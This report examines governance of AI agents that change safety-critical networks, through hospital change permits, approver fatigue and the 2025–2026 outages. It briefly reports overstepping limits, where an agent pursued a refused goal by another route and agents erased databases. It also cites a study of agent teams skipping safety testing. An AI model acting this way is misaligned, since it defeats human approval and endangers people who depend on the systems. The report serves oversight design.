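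An authorised change can still be unsafe. If the invented network company had authorised its agent to merge segments, the merge would not have counted as an unauthorised write, and the agent could have received a perfect score despite the late alarms. Malik and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, do not report how many outages the permitted changes caused or prevented, and they do not compare the agents with human engineers.

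The 1,474 playbook runs in the measurement period are also too few to settle the question. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n independent attempts, its true rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Even if none of the runs had caused a disruption, that would only show a rate below about 3/1,474, or 1 in 490.

The playbooks may be the most useful part of the design for a hospital. A permit can name a tested playbook much more precisely than it can describe everything an agent might do, and the agent can still diagnose the fault. An unfamiliar fault, however, has to wait for a person. The agent also chooses which playbooks to run and in what order, so it could still produce the merge by combining three that are harmless individually. Malik and colleagues concede that their checks on the values an agent enters match text patterns and cannot express every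 constraint on meaning. Keeping the monitors apart from the offices is such a constraint, so the hospital would have to test for it separately.

### When a permit stops being valid

The assessment behind a permit covers a particular agent on a particular network. The permit should therefore lapse as soon as the model developer replaces the agent's model, even if the new model scores better on general tests. The agent should then only recommend changes until someone has repeated the tests used to grant the permit.

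Changes in the hospital matter as much. A new kind of infusion pump may tolerate less delay than the monitors do, and a software update on the switches may alter how they apply priority rules. A near miss should also suspend the permit. The 2021 edition's definition of an incident includes an event that has not yet affected the service, so the hospital can act before a patient is in danger.

If the permit lapses too often, the network company will look for ways around it. The best way to prevent this is a quick set of repeatable tests that lets the agent return to work the same day.

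### How many disruptions to expect

Suppose that 1 change in 10,000 disrupts a clinical system, whether an engineer or an agent makes it. Engineers making 10 changes a day would cause 10 × 365 ÷ 10,000 = 0.37 disruptions a year, or about one every three years. An agent that replaces them and makes 20 times as many changes, 200 a day, would cause 200 × 365 ÷ 10,000 = 7.3 disruptions a year.

To get back to the human level, checks would have to stop 19 of every 20 harmful changes, which is 95%. If the engineers kept making their own 10 changes a day as well, the total would still be twice what it was before. The required percentage depends on how many changes the agent makes and how reliable it is:

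| Changes a day | Share that would cause a disruption | Disruptions a year without checks | Harmful changes the checks must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 36.5 | 99% |
| 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 7.3 | 95% |
| 200 | 1 in 50,000 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 40 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 75% |

Limiting the agent to 40 changes a day helps as much as making it five times more reliable, and the hospital can set that limit immediately. The hospital managed with 10 changes a day before, so it may not need 200.

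Two checks that each stop 80% of harmful changes would together stop 96% if they failed independently, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But if both rely on the same dependency list and a monitor is missing from it, both will miss the same change. In the worst case, the second check stops no harmful changes that the first one missed, and the hospital has 1.5 disruptions a year instead of 0.3.

Checks also stop some harmless changes. Malik and colleagues report that Microsoft's system refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. At that rate, the invented hospital's checks would refuse about 219 harmless changes a year and about seven harmful ones. Engineers who review the refusals may start to assume they are all mistakes.

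All the rates for the hospital are assumptions. Hegarty and colleagues found that staff at St James's often could not estimate how likely a network hazard was, so they scored hazards only by their effect on patients. The calculation also leaves out disruptions an agent prevents by repairing faults quickly. If the agent prevented eight disruptions a year, the hospital would be better off even without checks, but the hospital should measure that benefit before counting on it.

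Measuring the harm will take time too. By the same rule of thumb, the hospital would need about 30,000 changes without a disruption to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which would take 150 days at 200 changes a day. With checks that stop 95% of harmful changes, the target is 1 in 200,000, and the hospital would need 600,000 changes, or more than eight years, to show that the agent meets it. The model would change many times before then. The hospital should therefore also track something more frequent, such as how often a test alarm takes more than half the permitted time.

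### A sample permit

The invented hospital might issue this permit:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Restart a port that serves one office computer or printer. Lower the bandwidth limit on office backups, or restore it. Use only the tested playbook for each. |
| Place | Twelve named switches, and only ports that the dependency list marks as office ports. An unknown device counts as clinical. |
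| Time | 7 am to 7 pm every day, while the duty engineer is logged in |
| Rate | One change every ten minutes and no more than 40 a day. Stop after two failed repairs of the same fault. |
| Conditions before and after every change | Every monitor and pump is in the monitor segment. Every shared switch has the alarm priority rule. A test alarm crosses the network within 150 milliseconds (the monitor maker's limit is 250). |
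| Back-out plan | The switch restores its previous configuration after two minutes unless the test alarm succeeds. Engineers practise this every month. |
| Authority | The agent acts for the named duty engineer, whose account cannot change the monitor segment. |
| Accepted risk | No more than 0.37 expected disruptions a year, accepted in writing by the medical director |
| The permit lapses if | The model, the agent's tools or the switch software changes; a new type of medical device joins the network; the post of duty engineer or medical director is empty; a condition or a back-out fails; or 90 days pass. |
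| After it lapses | The agent may read the network's settings and recommend changes, but not make them. |

If the assumed rate of harmful changes is right, the checks need to stop 75% of them to meet the medical director's limit at 40 changes a day. The actual rate may be lower because the permit allows only office changes, but the hospital should not relax the checks without evidence that it is. The daily limit will leave some useful work undone, and the network company may object that it bought an agent that can make 200 changes a day. The hospital can offer to raise the daily limit when the permit is renewed if test alarms have kept arriving quickly.

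Suppose the router becomes congested one afternoon. The agent cannot merge the segments because that change isn't permitted, and the duty engineer's account can't make it either. The agent lowers the bandwidth limit on office backups, waits for the test alarm and checks the router again. If the router is still congested, the agent sends the duty engineer its diagnosis, and some office staff have a slow network that afternoon. If this happens every day, the hospital probably needs a faster router.

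## Whether a human approver can carry the responsibility

A permit leaves some changes for a person to decide, and many organisations would rather have a person approve every risky change. If an approved change hurts someone, it is fair to hold the approver responsible only if they could see which systems the change would affect, had time to check them, knew enough to judge the danger and could refuse. People who approve an agent's changes often lack at least one of these, and whoever should have provided it shares the responsibility.

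### What an approval needs

Approvers need to know what a change will do, which is rarely clear from the command. Suppose the agent in the invented hospital asks the duty engineer for permission to "merge VLAN 20 into VLAN 10". The engineer would probably answer differently if the request read "40 bedside monitors lose their alarm priority". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. Users' reviews played a part in 105 of them, and in 31 of those the request showed a command without its effects. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

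Approvers also need enough knowledge to notice a mistake that looks correct. In Nolan (2026), *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, David Loker of the code review company CodeRabbit describes code from an AI assistant that looked valid but relied on wrong assumptions about the company's system. The code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the database. The hospital's duty engineer can judge whether a merge will relieve congestion but may not know how quickly a nurse must reach a patient whose heart rhythm has changed. For changes near the monitors, the engineer should have a clinical engineer to call.

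When an approver refuses a command, the refusal must also stop the agent from reaching the same result another way. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent carried on with another approach. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. If the duty engineer refused the merge, the agent might instead start moving the monitors' ports one at a time. Some products also let the approver change a proposed action before it runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person to do this.

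The approver must also be free to refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an agent's output oversee it. The duty engineer works for a company whose contract rewards uptime, so someone else should decide on any change that could delay an alarm.

### Twenty hours of review a day

Suppose a careful review takes six minutes: two to read the request, two to look up the affected devices on the dependency list and two to compare the change with other recent ones. This is much quicker than the full risk assessment behind a permit. For the agent's 200 changes a day, it still comes to:

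200 × 6 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours

That is 7,300 hours a year. If an employee works about 1,600 hours a year, the network company needs four to five people who do nothing but review changes. The 10 changes a day that engineers used to make would have taken one hour to review.

If one engineer reviews every change in an eight-hour shift without breaks, there are 2.4 minutes for each. If the engineer can spare only two hours, there are 36 seconds for each, enough to read the request and little else.

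Hiring five reviewers would solve the problem of time, but their work would be very dull. At the rate assumed earlier, 1 harmful change in 10,000, each reviewer would see only one or two a year and approve some 10,000 harmless ones in between. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. By the three-hundredth request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so the system that refers more actions may protect people less. The comparison is an illustration, not a measurement, but it matches what users do. In 80 of the file-damage reports, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

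### Why people approve what they should refuse

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Approval fatigue is the habit of agreeing that reviewers develop after many requests. Giving reviewers fewer requests reduces fatigue, but a well-rested reviewer may still trust the agent too much.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured how often people approve actions that go beyond an agent's task. Participants who reviewed actions one by one approved 96 of 238 such requests, or 40.3%. The 34 participants averaged only seven of these requests each, so volume probably doesn't explain the result. The figure doesn't show whether they approved the requests out of misplaced trust or inattention.

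If the hospital's reviewers missed the same share, about 2.9 of the expected 7.3 disruptions a year would still happen. That is about eight times the 0.37 a year the hospital had before the agent was introduced. Network engineers may do better in their own field, but they would also see dangerous requests far less often than the participants did, which makes it harder to stay alert.

The Singapore Consensus reports that Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft wants people to review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. The argument is sound, although fewer interruptions also make these companies' agents easier to sell. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit the weakness by tiring reviewers out or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

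A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work. If the network company's engineers approved 99% of requests because they had stopped reading them, the company might wrongly conclude that the agent is reliable.

### The outages of November 2026

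On Monday 16 November 2026, service interruptions at Wells Fargo, Chase, Bank of America and US Bank affected millions of customers. This was the third nationwide banking interruption in seven days, according to WSOC-TV's *Customers fear systemic vulnerability amid wave of tech failures* (2026). The next day, the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, worked only intermittently. Officials staggered arrivals so that tens of thousands of employees would not log on at once, according to Matishak's *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (2026).

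The NSA described the work that preceded the failure as "routine maintenance", according to ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). The director of national intelligence and other sources attributed the outage to the patching of flaws in the programming language PHP, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. In Stanciuc (2026), *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, three anonymous people say that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that hurried patches for flaws found by AI were to blame for the outages. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, later gave much the same explanation publicly, according to Betz (2026), *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.

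The link to patching is fairly well supported for the NSA and Bank of America, but relies more on second-hand accounts for the other banks. One of Matishak's sources said the NSA's network had been unstable for weeks, so the patches may have been only part of the problem. Other failures that month had different causes. Microsoft blamed an old bug for its outage, and *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) traces the ground stop to a newly installed router.

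AI tools have given IT departments far more flaws to fix. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400, up from about 170 a year earlier. In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), the security executive Yuval Itzchakov says that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. Barmann adds that companies now install patches midweek that they would once have saved for a weekend night.

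The accounts of these outages document AI finding the flaws, but none identifies who approved the patches or shows that an agent installed them. Still, a person who has to approve hundreds of urgent patches faces the same difficulty as one who approves an agent's changes.

People in the industry disagree about what went wrong. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, argues in Forlini (2026), *'A failure of implementation'*, that companies deployed the tools badly. He says the AI may fail to predict what a fix will break, and the person approving the fix "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If Shah is right, approvers mainly lacked information.

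Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the disruption a necessary phase. He expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair their old software, and compares the work to closing a cracked bridge before it collapses. On this view, an approver could do everything right and still cause an outage. Jeff Collins, chief executive of the IT company WanAware, blames the procedures for testing and installing software. He says AI finds flaws faster than people can test and deploy the fixes. That would put most of the responsibility on the managers who accepted the extra patches without adding capacity to test them.

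Steinhauer is probably right that the repairs had to happen, but a transport department chooses when to close a bridge and warns drivers first. The pipeline explanation best fits the available evidence. A congressional official quoted in Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, said that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for". Shah's missing information is arguably part of the same failure, because a pipeline built for this load would test each fix against the connected systems before anyone approved it.

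### The nearest person takes the blame

After a failure, a human approver can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may attribute responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the person's expense. Elish's research covers the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France Airbus in 2009.

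Elish argues in University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* that shared control is more complicated in practice than the idea of a "human in the loop" implies, especially when someone has to answer for the result. That idea is reassuring because it suggests that human judgement can always override the machine.

A December outage at Amazon's cloud business may be a recent example. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that the outage followed changes Amazon's Kiro AI coding tool made with engineers' permission. Amazon called this "user error". That may be accurate, since somebody allowed the changes, but the term covers only the part played by the engineer closest to them. A fuller account would cover who set the tool's permissions, whether the engineers could see what it was about to do, and how many other changes they had to review that day.

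Some people who take the blame deserve it. The engineer Alexey Grigorev let Anthropic's coding agent handle changes to a website from start to finish, and it erased a database holding years of course material. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff and told Fortune that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes. He had chosen the tool, removed the safety checks, and could have required the agent to ask first, so he had the control that Elish's operators lacked.

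For the invented hospital, investigators could ask which of the approver's needs went unmet:

| What was missing | How it might look after the merge | Who should have provided it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The request did not mention the 40 monitors | The hospital's risk manager, through the dependency list, and the agent provider, through the request screen |
| Time | The engineer had 36 seconds per change | The network company's managers |
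| Competence | The engineer had no clinical engineer to ask | The hospital and the network company |
| Power to refuse | The agent tried another route, or a manager overruled the refusal | The agent provider or the network company |

If the request was complete and the engineer approved the merge without reading it, the engineer should answer for the approval. An engineer who knows the queue of requests is too long also has a duty to report it. If a manager receives that report and leaves the queue as it is, the manager bears most of the blame for a hurried approval.

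### More reviewers, or one with authority

Adding reviewers may not help if each leaves the overall result to somebody else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in AI agents by giving the same programming task to a single agent and to a team of nine, with a project manager dividing the work among eight coders. The program had to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

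The agents' goals were to treat at least 95% of the patients with sepsis and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445. No program could therefore meet both goals. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients that the program treated.

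Across five of Anthropic's models, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams. For Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the gap was 59 points. Its teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that this does not prove the behaviours caused the gap, because they only observed the behaviours and did not assign them.

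They then tried to close the gap. Giving each coder a reviewer did not reliably work, nor did having the coders or the manager review the parts, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not work either. Requiring coders to refer safety concerns to the manager, much like a hospital's approval queue, also failed, plausibly because a manager can only act on concerns that somebody notices, and the coders seldom tested the whole program.

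Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the team's score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32. On a second task, a news recommender meant to limit misinformation, a lead alone added only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The lead and the specification together added 8.5, still short of the single agent's advantage of 12.4. Authority seems to work better when the person or agent holding it also has a clear definition of safety.

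The study used only Anthropic's models, and two of its four researchers work for Anthropic. Its safety lead was also an agent, so human reviewers may behave differently. But an engineer who sees one network change at a time is in much the same position as a coder who sees one part of a program. Only a test of the whole alarm route would have revealed the danger of the merge. The hospital's risk manager can already stop the agent and is a sensible person to make responsible for the whole route.

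### Using people's attention well

A change permit takes most routine changes out of the queue, but rules written in advance can let through actions that a person reviewing each one would block. Among the first 94 participants in the experiment on agent overreach, those who wrote policies beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. Only 16 of them wrote policies, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The hospital can reduce this risk by checking which of last month's changes a draft permit would have allowed.

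Reviewing a random one in ten changes would take only two hours a day, but at the assumed rate it would find a harmful change only about once in 500 days, possibly after the change had taken effect. Random sampling is more useful for checking whether the agent's descriptions match what it did.

Planted errors are a better test of the reviewers, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends them along with rotating people between tasks. If the hospital plants 20 dangerous requests in the queue over a month and the reviewers catch 15, it knows they miss roughly a quarter. The system must prevent a planted request from running if someone approves it.

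Automatic checks can cover all 200 changes, and a test alarm works as well at the end of a shift as at the beginning. Someone other than the agent provider should write the checks. The reviewers in the Srinivasan study ran on the same model as the coders, which may be one reason their reviews added so little. A person still has to decide what the checks test and answer for that decision, but it comes up a few times a year and leaves time to consult the wards.

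None of this works if managers can keep adding requests to the queue. Managers decide how many changes the agent proposes and how many people review them, and the duty engineer's hours are limited. Money alone is not enough. Bank of America's outages came a month after PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the bank had assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to fixing flaws found by AI.

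The network company should set a limit that follows from the time available:

requests per day = minutes set aside for review ÷ minutes per request

A duty engineer who has two hours a day for reviews can check 20 requests at six minutes each. Further requests wait until the next day unless a manager brings in another reviewer. EU law sets oversight duties for some AI systems, but a hospital in any country can write this daily limit into its contract.

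Most security patches can probably wait a day for review, although a delay leaves the network open to attack and nobody can be sure in advance which patches can wait. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck said that of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, only 1,363 were known to have been exploited, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. If a patch cannot wait, a manager should authorise it in their own name and record why, so that the engineer answers only for the requests they had time to read.

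## Sharing responsibility when infrastructure serves many organisations

The medical standard can name one accountable body because a hospital usually controls both its network and the equipment on it. A telecoms, cloud or power company may serve thousands of parties that depend on it, and none of them has authority over the company or over each other. The company that proposes a change should then have to find out whom it could endanger, regardless of whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. It will sometimes get this wrong, as the telecoms company Optus did in September 2025, when work on a firewall blocked emergency calls across much of Australia. Organisations that people's lives depend on therefore also need a fallback that the company cannot break.

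### What the operator cannot see

A hospital can send someone round the wards to list its monitors. A telecoms company knows each customer's location and the connection speed they bought, but usually not what they use the connection for. A clinic's line might carry its appointment diary or the alarms of heart patients at home, and the clinic can switch from one to the other without telling anyone.

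Often the operator has no contract with the organisation that depends on it. Suppose an ambulance service rents its dispatch software from a small firm, which runs the software on a cloud company's servers. The cloud company has no contract with the ambulance service and sees only the software firm, one of its thousands of customers. If its contract with the firm promises 99.9% availability, the servers may be down for 0.001 × 8,760 = 8.8 hours a year. The cloud company's agent could therefore stop the dispatch software for a whole night shift without breaching the contract.

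The ambulance service cannot inspect the agent's changes either, because the cloud company has good reasons to keep the details of its systems private. And if each of 5,000 customers could veto a change, even security patches would rarely be installed.

One failure can therefore affect otherwise unconnected people. When the network of Telstra, Australia's largest telecoms company, fell out of sync in July 2026, the failure disrupted trains in two states, stopped some shops from taking card payments and kept more than 600 emergency calls from connecting, according to The Daily Aus' *Telstra faces Senate inquiry after major outage last week*. Telstra then checked on 639 callers and found seven who needed help. SBS News' *Independent review finds Telstra failed to prioritise systems behind major network outage* (2026) reports that an independent review found the company had failed to prioritise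 the systems behind the outage. The US ground stop showed that air travel has the same weakness.

### The Optus firewall upgrade

The Optus outage is the best-documented case in which a routine change to a shared network blocked emergency calls. People made the change, but an agent could easily have made the same mistakes.

Optus pays the equipment maker Nokia to do much of its network operations. In September 2025, Nokia's engineers were upgrading the software on 18 firewalls and had finished 15 without trouble, according to *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post by the reliability engineer Hochstein on the blog Surfing Complexity. The sixteenth was at an exchange in South Australia. Shortly after midnight on 18 September, the engineers took the gateway there out of service without first rerouting its traffic.

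Ordinary calls failed briefly and then connected through another gateway. Most calls to 000 (Triple Zero), the Australian emergency number, never got through, because a phone has to register again for each emergency call. With the gateway gone, each phone had to determine whether to try another gateway, another company's network or another radio technology.

Optus's board commissioned Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company, to review the outage. TelSoc, an Australian telecoms society, republished a detailed account of her findings from the trade newsletter CommsDay. Schott counted at least ten mistakes. The first was an Optus engineer's decision to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution", which had not been done in any of the six earlier upgrades of this type of firewall. Nokia then picked a procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include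 the diversion, although a newer one was available, and three reviewers missed the omission. Nokia told Optus that the work would start that night, got no reply and went ahead.

Nokia had also classed the change as both urgent and "no impact", so the change skipped a deeper engineering review. The work was spread over two nights, for reasons Schott could not establish. Doing it in a single session would have cut the gateway's outage from 14 hours to about six.

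A change permit based on the six earlier upgrades would have covered the upgrade but not the isolation. An agent that added its own precaution would have gone beyond what people had assessed, even if the extra step looked safer.

People attempted 605 emergency calls, of which 150 connected and 455 apparently did not. Other figures circulate because an early government count, in the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-187 documents released*, put the number of affected calls at 624. The number of deaths is less certain. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that the outage was initially linked to four. In October 2025, a senior official told the Senate there were three, in Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. Optus later said two, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry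 recommends*. Coroners were still investigating in September 2026.

### Why the fallback failed

A phone that cannot reach its own network is supposed to place an emergency call through any other network in range (known as "camping on"). Only 66 of the 605 calls went through another network, and another 84 took a different path within Optus.

Schott traced part of the problem to a timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying to connect an emergency call. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because the regulator was concerned about some Google phones that could not reconnect after a failed emergency call. Google had already advised owners to fix the fault with a software update. Other Australian networks set the timer to between 150 and 600 seconds. The short setting seems to have made it harder for other phones to reach another network, and Optus has since restored the timer to 600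 seconds.

Phones also behaved differently from one another. In laboratory tests, some searched for a 3G network, which Australian companies had shut down in 2024, and connected to another carrier only after 40 to 60 seconds, while others never connected to one. No company had tested the combination of phone, timer and missing 3G network, because each was responsible for only part of it.

### Who failed to tell whom

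The warnings began within minutes and went on all day:

| Time | Who had the warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes after work began | Nokia's engineers, from an alert | They took it for a side effect of the upgrade |
| About half an hour later | Optus's engineers, from a second alert | They asked Nokia whether it was related, and nobody investigated |
| After the night's work | The engineers checking the result | They missed a rising rate of failed calls |
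| 10.13 am to 2.11 pm | Five customers who rang Optus | Call centre staff followed a script about immediate danger and did not pass the reports on |
| 1.31 pm | South Australia's ambulance service | It told Optus, which tested emergency calls and declared a major incident 20 minutes later |
| 2.45 pm | The federal department in charge of communications | Optus emailed an old address, and soon afterwards reported that the fault was over and had affected up to 10 calls |
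| About 3.30 pm the next day | The same department | It learned the full impact from the regulator |

The old email address had been out of use for only seven days. *Optus outage email went astray* (The New Daily, 2025) reports that officials told the Senate they had warned companies weeks ahead, but a senator asked why they had not set up an automatic reply. Both points seem fair.

Telstra answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country but did not notice the Optus outage. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra answers about 32,000 emergency calls a day, so the missing calls fell within normal variation. The 455 missing calls were about 2.4% of what Telstra would expect in 14 hours. Optus's monitoring had a similar weakness because it added up emergency calls for the whole country. When Optus did contact Telstra, it first mistyped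 an email address and then sent a notice with a repair time a day in the future.

The ambulance service and five customers understood the fault better than the engineers did, but they had no way to reach anyone who could reverse the change. Where an AI agent makes the changes, emergency services should have a phone number for an engineer with the authority to stop the agent and undo its recent changes.

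Schott concluded that the mistakes "can only be explained by a lack of care" and of discipline in following procedure. Hochstein strongly disagrees in Surfing Complexity. The engineer who isolated the gateway was following the procedure that Nokia had selected and three people had reviewed, and Schott does not explain why Nokia selected it. Hochstein is more convincing, and his point matters more for agents, because nobody can fix an agent by telling it to care. Schott is more helpful on the contract. She describes low morale at Nokia's operation in India, which may have discouraged staff from questioning Optus's instructions, and suggests that Optus treat Nokia more as a partner.

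### The duties that followed

Some of the rules now in force were planned before the September outage. After an earlier Optus failure in November 2023, a government review recommended a Triple Zero Custodian with "overarching responsibility" for the whole emergency call system, according to Sparke Helmore's *Why is everyone suddenly talking about Triple Zero?*. In April 2025, the telecoms regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), announced duties for telecoms companies to test that their networks can carry emergency calls, share outage information with emergency services and report the cause of a major outage within 45 days (*Stronger consumer protections during telco outages*, ACMA, 2025). These duties took effect on 1 November, six weeks after the outage.

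The Custodian already existed in September but had no legal powers. The Parliament of Australia's *Telecommunications Legislation Amendment (Triple Zero Custodian and Emergency Calling Powers) Act 2025* (2025), in force since 31 October 2025, provided them. The head of the communications department holds the post and oversees how well emergency calling works. The Custodian can ask ACMA to issue a direction to a telecoms company, and ACMA must normally do so within seven days. Under a direction, the company may have to provide information about how it tests its software, or consult other organisations and develop new procedures. A company that ignores a direction can face a penalty of A$30 million per contravention.

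The first direction, in November 2025, required Optus to explain how it tests for outages before changing its systems, according to ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026). It would make sense to ask the same of any company about to deploy an agent. But the Act's list of directions does not include stopping or reversing a change. If an agent were blocking emergency calls, the Custodian could demand to know what the agent had done, but switching it off would be left to the company.

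The Custodian did not take over the risk either. The Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) describes the Custodian as a coordinator that "is not the regulator", and leaves telecoms companies legally responsible for carrying emergency calls at all times. In July 2026, ACMA took Optus Mobile to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of emergency call rules, with penalties of up to A$250,000 each, or about A$251 million in total. ACMA (2026) names only Optus Mobile as the defendant, although Nokia's engineers carried out the work.

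### Railways: the proposer coordinates

European railways already have to divide responsibility between companies, because a train, its track and its signals often have different owners. The EU's 2013 regulation on a common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment gives the main responsibility to the "proposer", the company that wants to make a change.

The proposer first decides whether a change that affects safety is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether anyone could monitor and reverse it. It also has to count earlier small changes that nobody considered significant. This rule would be useful for an agent that makes 200 small changes a day. If the change is significant, the proposer identifies the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the change with a similar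 system or estimating the risk directly. An independent body checks the work.

Where two companies' systems meet, the companies must identify the hazards together, with the proposer coordinating their work. A company that cannot carry out a safety measure itself may transfer responsibility for the hazard to another company only if that company agrees. If they cannot agree, the proposer has to find a solution.

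Under this rule, Optus would have had to ask the other networks, and perhaps the phone makers, what happens to emergency calls when a gateway becomes unavailable. Nokia's unanswered message would not have counted as agreement. But the method relies on the proposer to judge which changes are significant. A company that believed a change had "no impact" would have skipped the process, just as Nokia skipped the deeper review.

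The deployer of an agent that works across company boundaries should be the proposer. The agent could exchange lists of hazards with another company's agent in seconds, but people would still have to accept the hazards, so the companies would need a joint change permit. A joint permit is practical on a railway, where the companies know each other. A cloud company cannot meet all its customers, so it would need to consult representatives of hospitals, emergency services and other safety-critical users.

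### Industrial control: the asset owner decides

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for the systems that run factories, power grids and water plants. It divides the work among asset owners, service providers and product suppliers, and sets requirements for each. The asset owner operates the equipment and is accountable for its security. Service providers install or maintain the equipment, and product suppliers develop and support its components. The asset owner groups equipment with similar security needs into "zones" and controls the connections between them, called "conduits".

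Suppose a power company hires a contractor that uses an agent to maintain the company's substations. The power company is the asset owner, the contractor is a service provider, and the agent provider is a product supplier. These roles fit an agent better than the medical standard's broad group of IT suppliers because they separate the company that built the agent from the one that uses it. The contractor cannot dismiss a bad change as a product fault if it gave the agent more access than the job required.

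If the same agent also adjusts the telecoms links between the substations, it is changing equipment that has a different asset owner, so the power company's approval is not enough. The agent should have a separate account for each owner's equipment, and either owner should be able to close the conduit without the other's permission.

A weakness of the series is that it gives no role to a hospital that relies on the electricity, because the hospital owns none of the power company's equipment. The series also deals mainly with security against attackers, so an authorised agent could make a mistake while still meeting many of the requirements.

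### Cloud services: a line between provider and customer

Cloud companies divide duties with their customers through a "shared responsibility model". In Amazon's version, Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which includes the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one machine among many customers, while the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes its data, accounts and settings. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual server has to patch the operating system itself, but the provider does the patching for a customer that rents a finished application.

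This model works for millions of customers because nobody has to negotiate. But the provider decides how to divide the work, and the model divides only tasks. If an ambulance service's dispatch software stops because the software firm chose a single data centre and the cloud company shut that centre for maintenance, each company can show that it did its own job. The model does not mention the ambulance service because it is the software firm's customer, not the cloud company's.

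An agent makes it harder to tell where the cloud provider's responsibility ends and the customer's begins. Microsoft supplies the Azure SRE Agent, for example, but the agent works on the customer's side with permissions the customer grants. Under a strict reading, the customer is responsible for whatever the agent changes there, even if the fault is in Microsoft's software.

### When two companies' agents change the same system

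Suppose an emergency call centre reaches its cloud software by two routes, north and south. A telecoms company's agent maintains the northern link, and the cloud company's agent maintains the router on the southern one. Each agent has a sensible rule to restart its equipment only if the other route is working. One night, both agents check at the same moment. Each finds the other route working and restarts its equipment, so the call centre loses both routes even though both agents followed their rules.

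Database engineers call this error "write skew". Locking each device while an agent works on it does not prevent it, because the agents changed different devices. They need a shared lock that protects the condition that at least one route works. One agent would reserve the right to interrupt a route while the other waits. The reservation should expire after a few minutes in case the first agent crashes, but the next agent must still check that both routes are up before interrupting one.

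The clash is more likely than it sounds. Suppose each agent restarts its equipment once a night, at a random moment between 2 and 3 am, and takes ten seconds from check to restart. They clash if they check within ten seconds of each other. The chance of this is about 20/3,600, or 0.56% a night, which is about two nights a year. Sharing a quiet hour makes clashes more frequent, since spreading the restarts over 24 hours would reduce them to about one in 12 years.

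A lock can make two agents take turns, but it cannot resolve conflicting aims. One agent may keep moving traffic to the cheaper route while the other moves it back to the faster one. If the traffic moves every ten minutes and each move interrupts calls for two seconds, the call centre loses almost five minutes a day. People have to decide beforehand which aim takes priority, for example that a limit on delay outranks cost. Both agents should also stop and alert a person after reversing each other twice.

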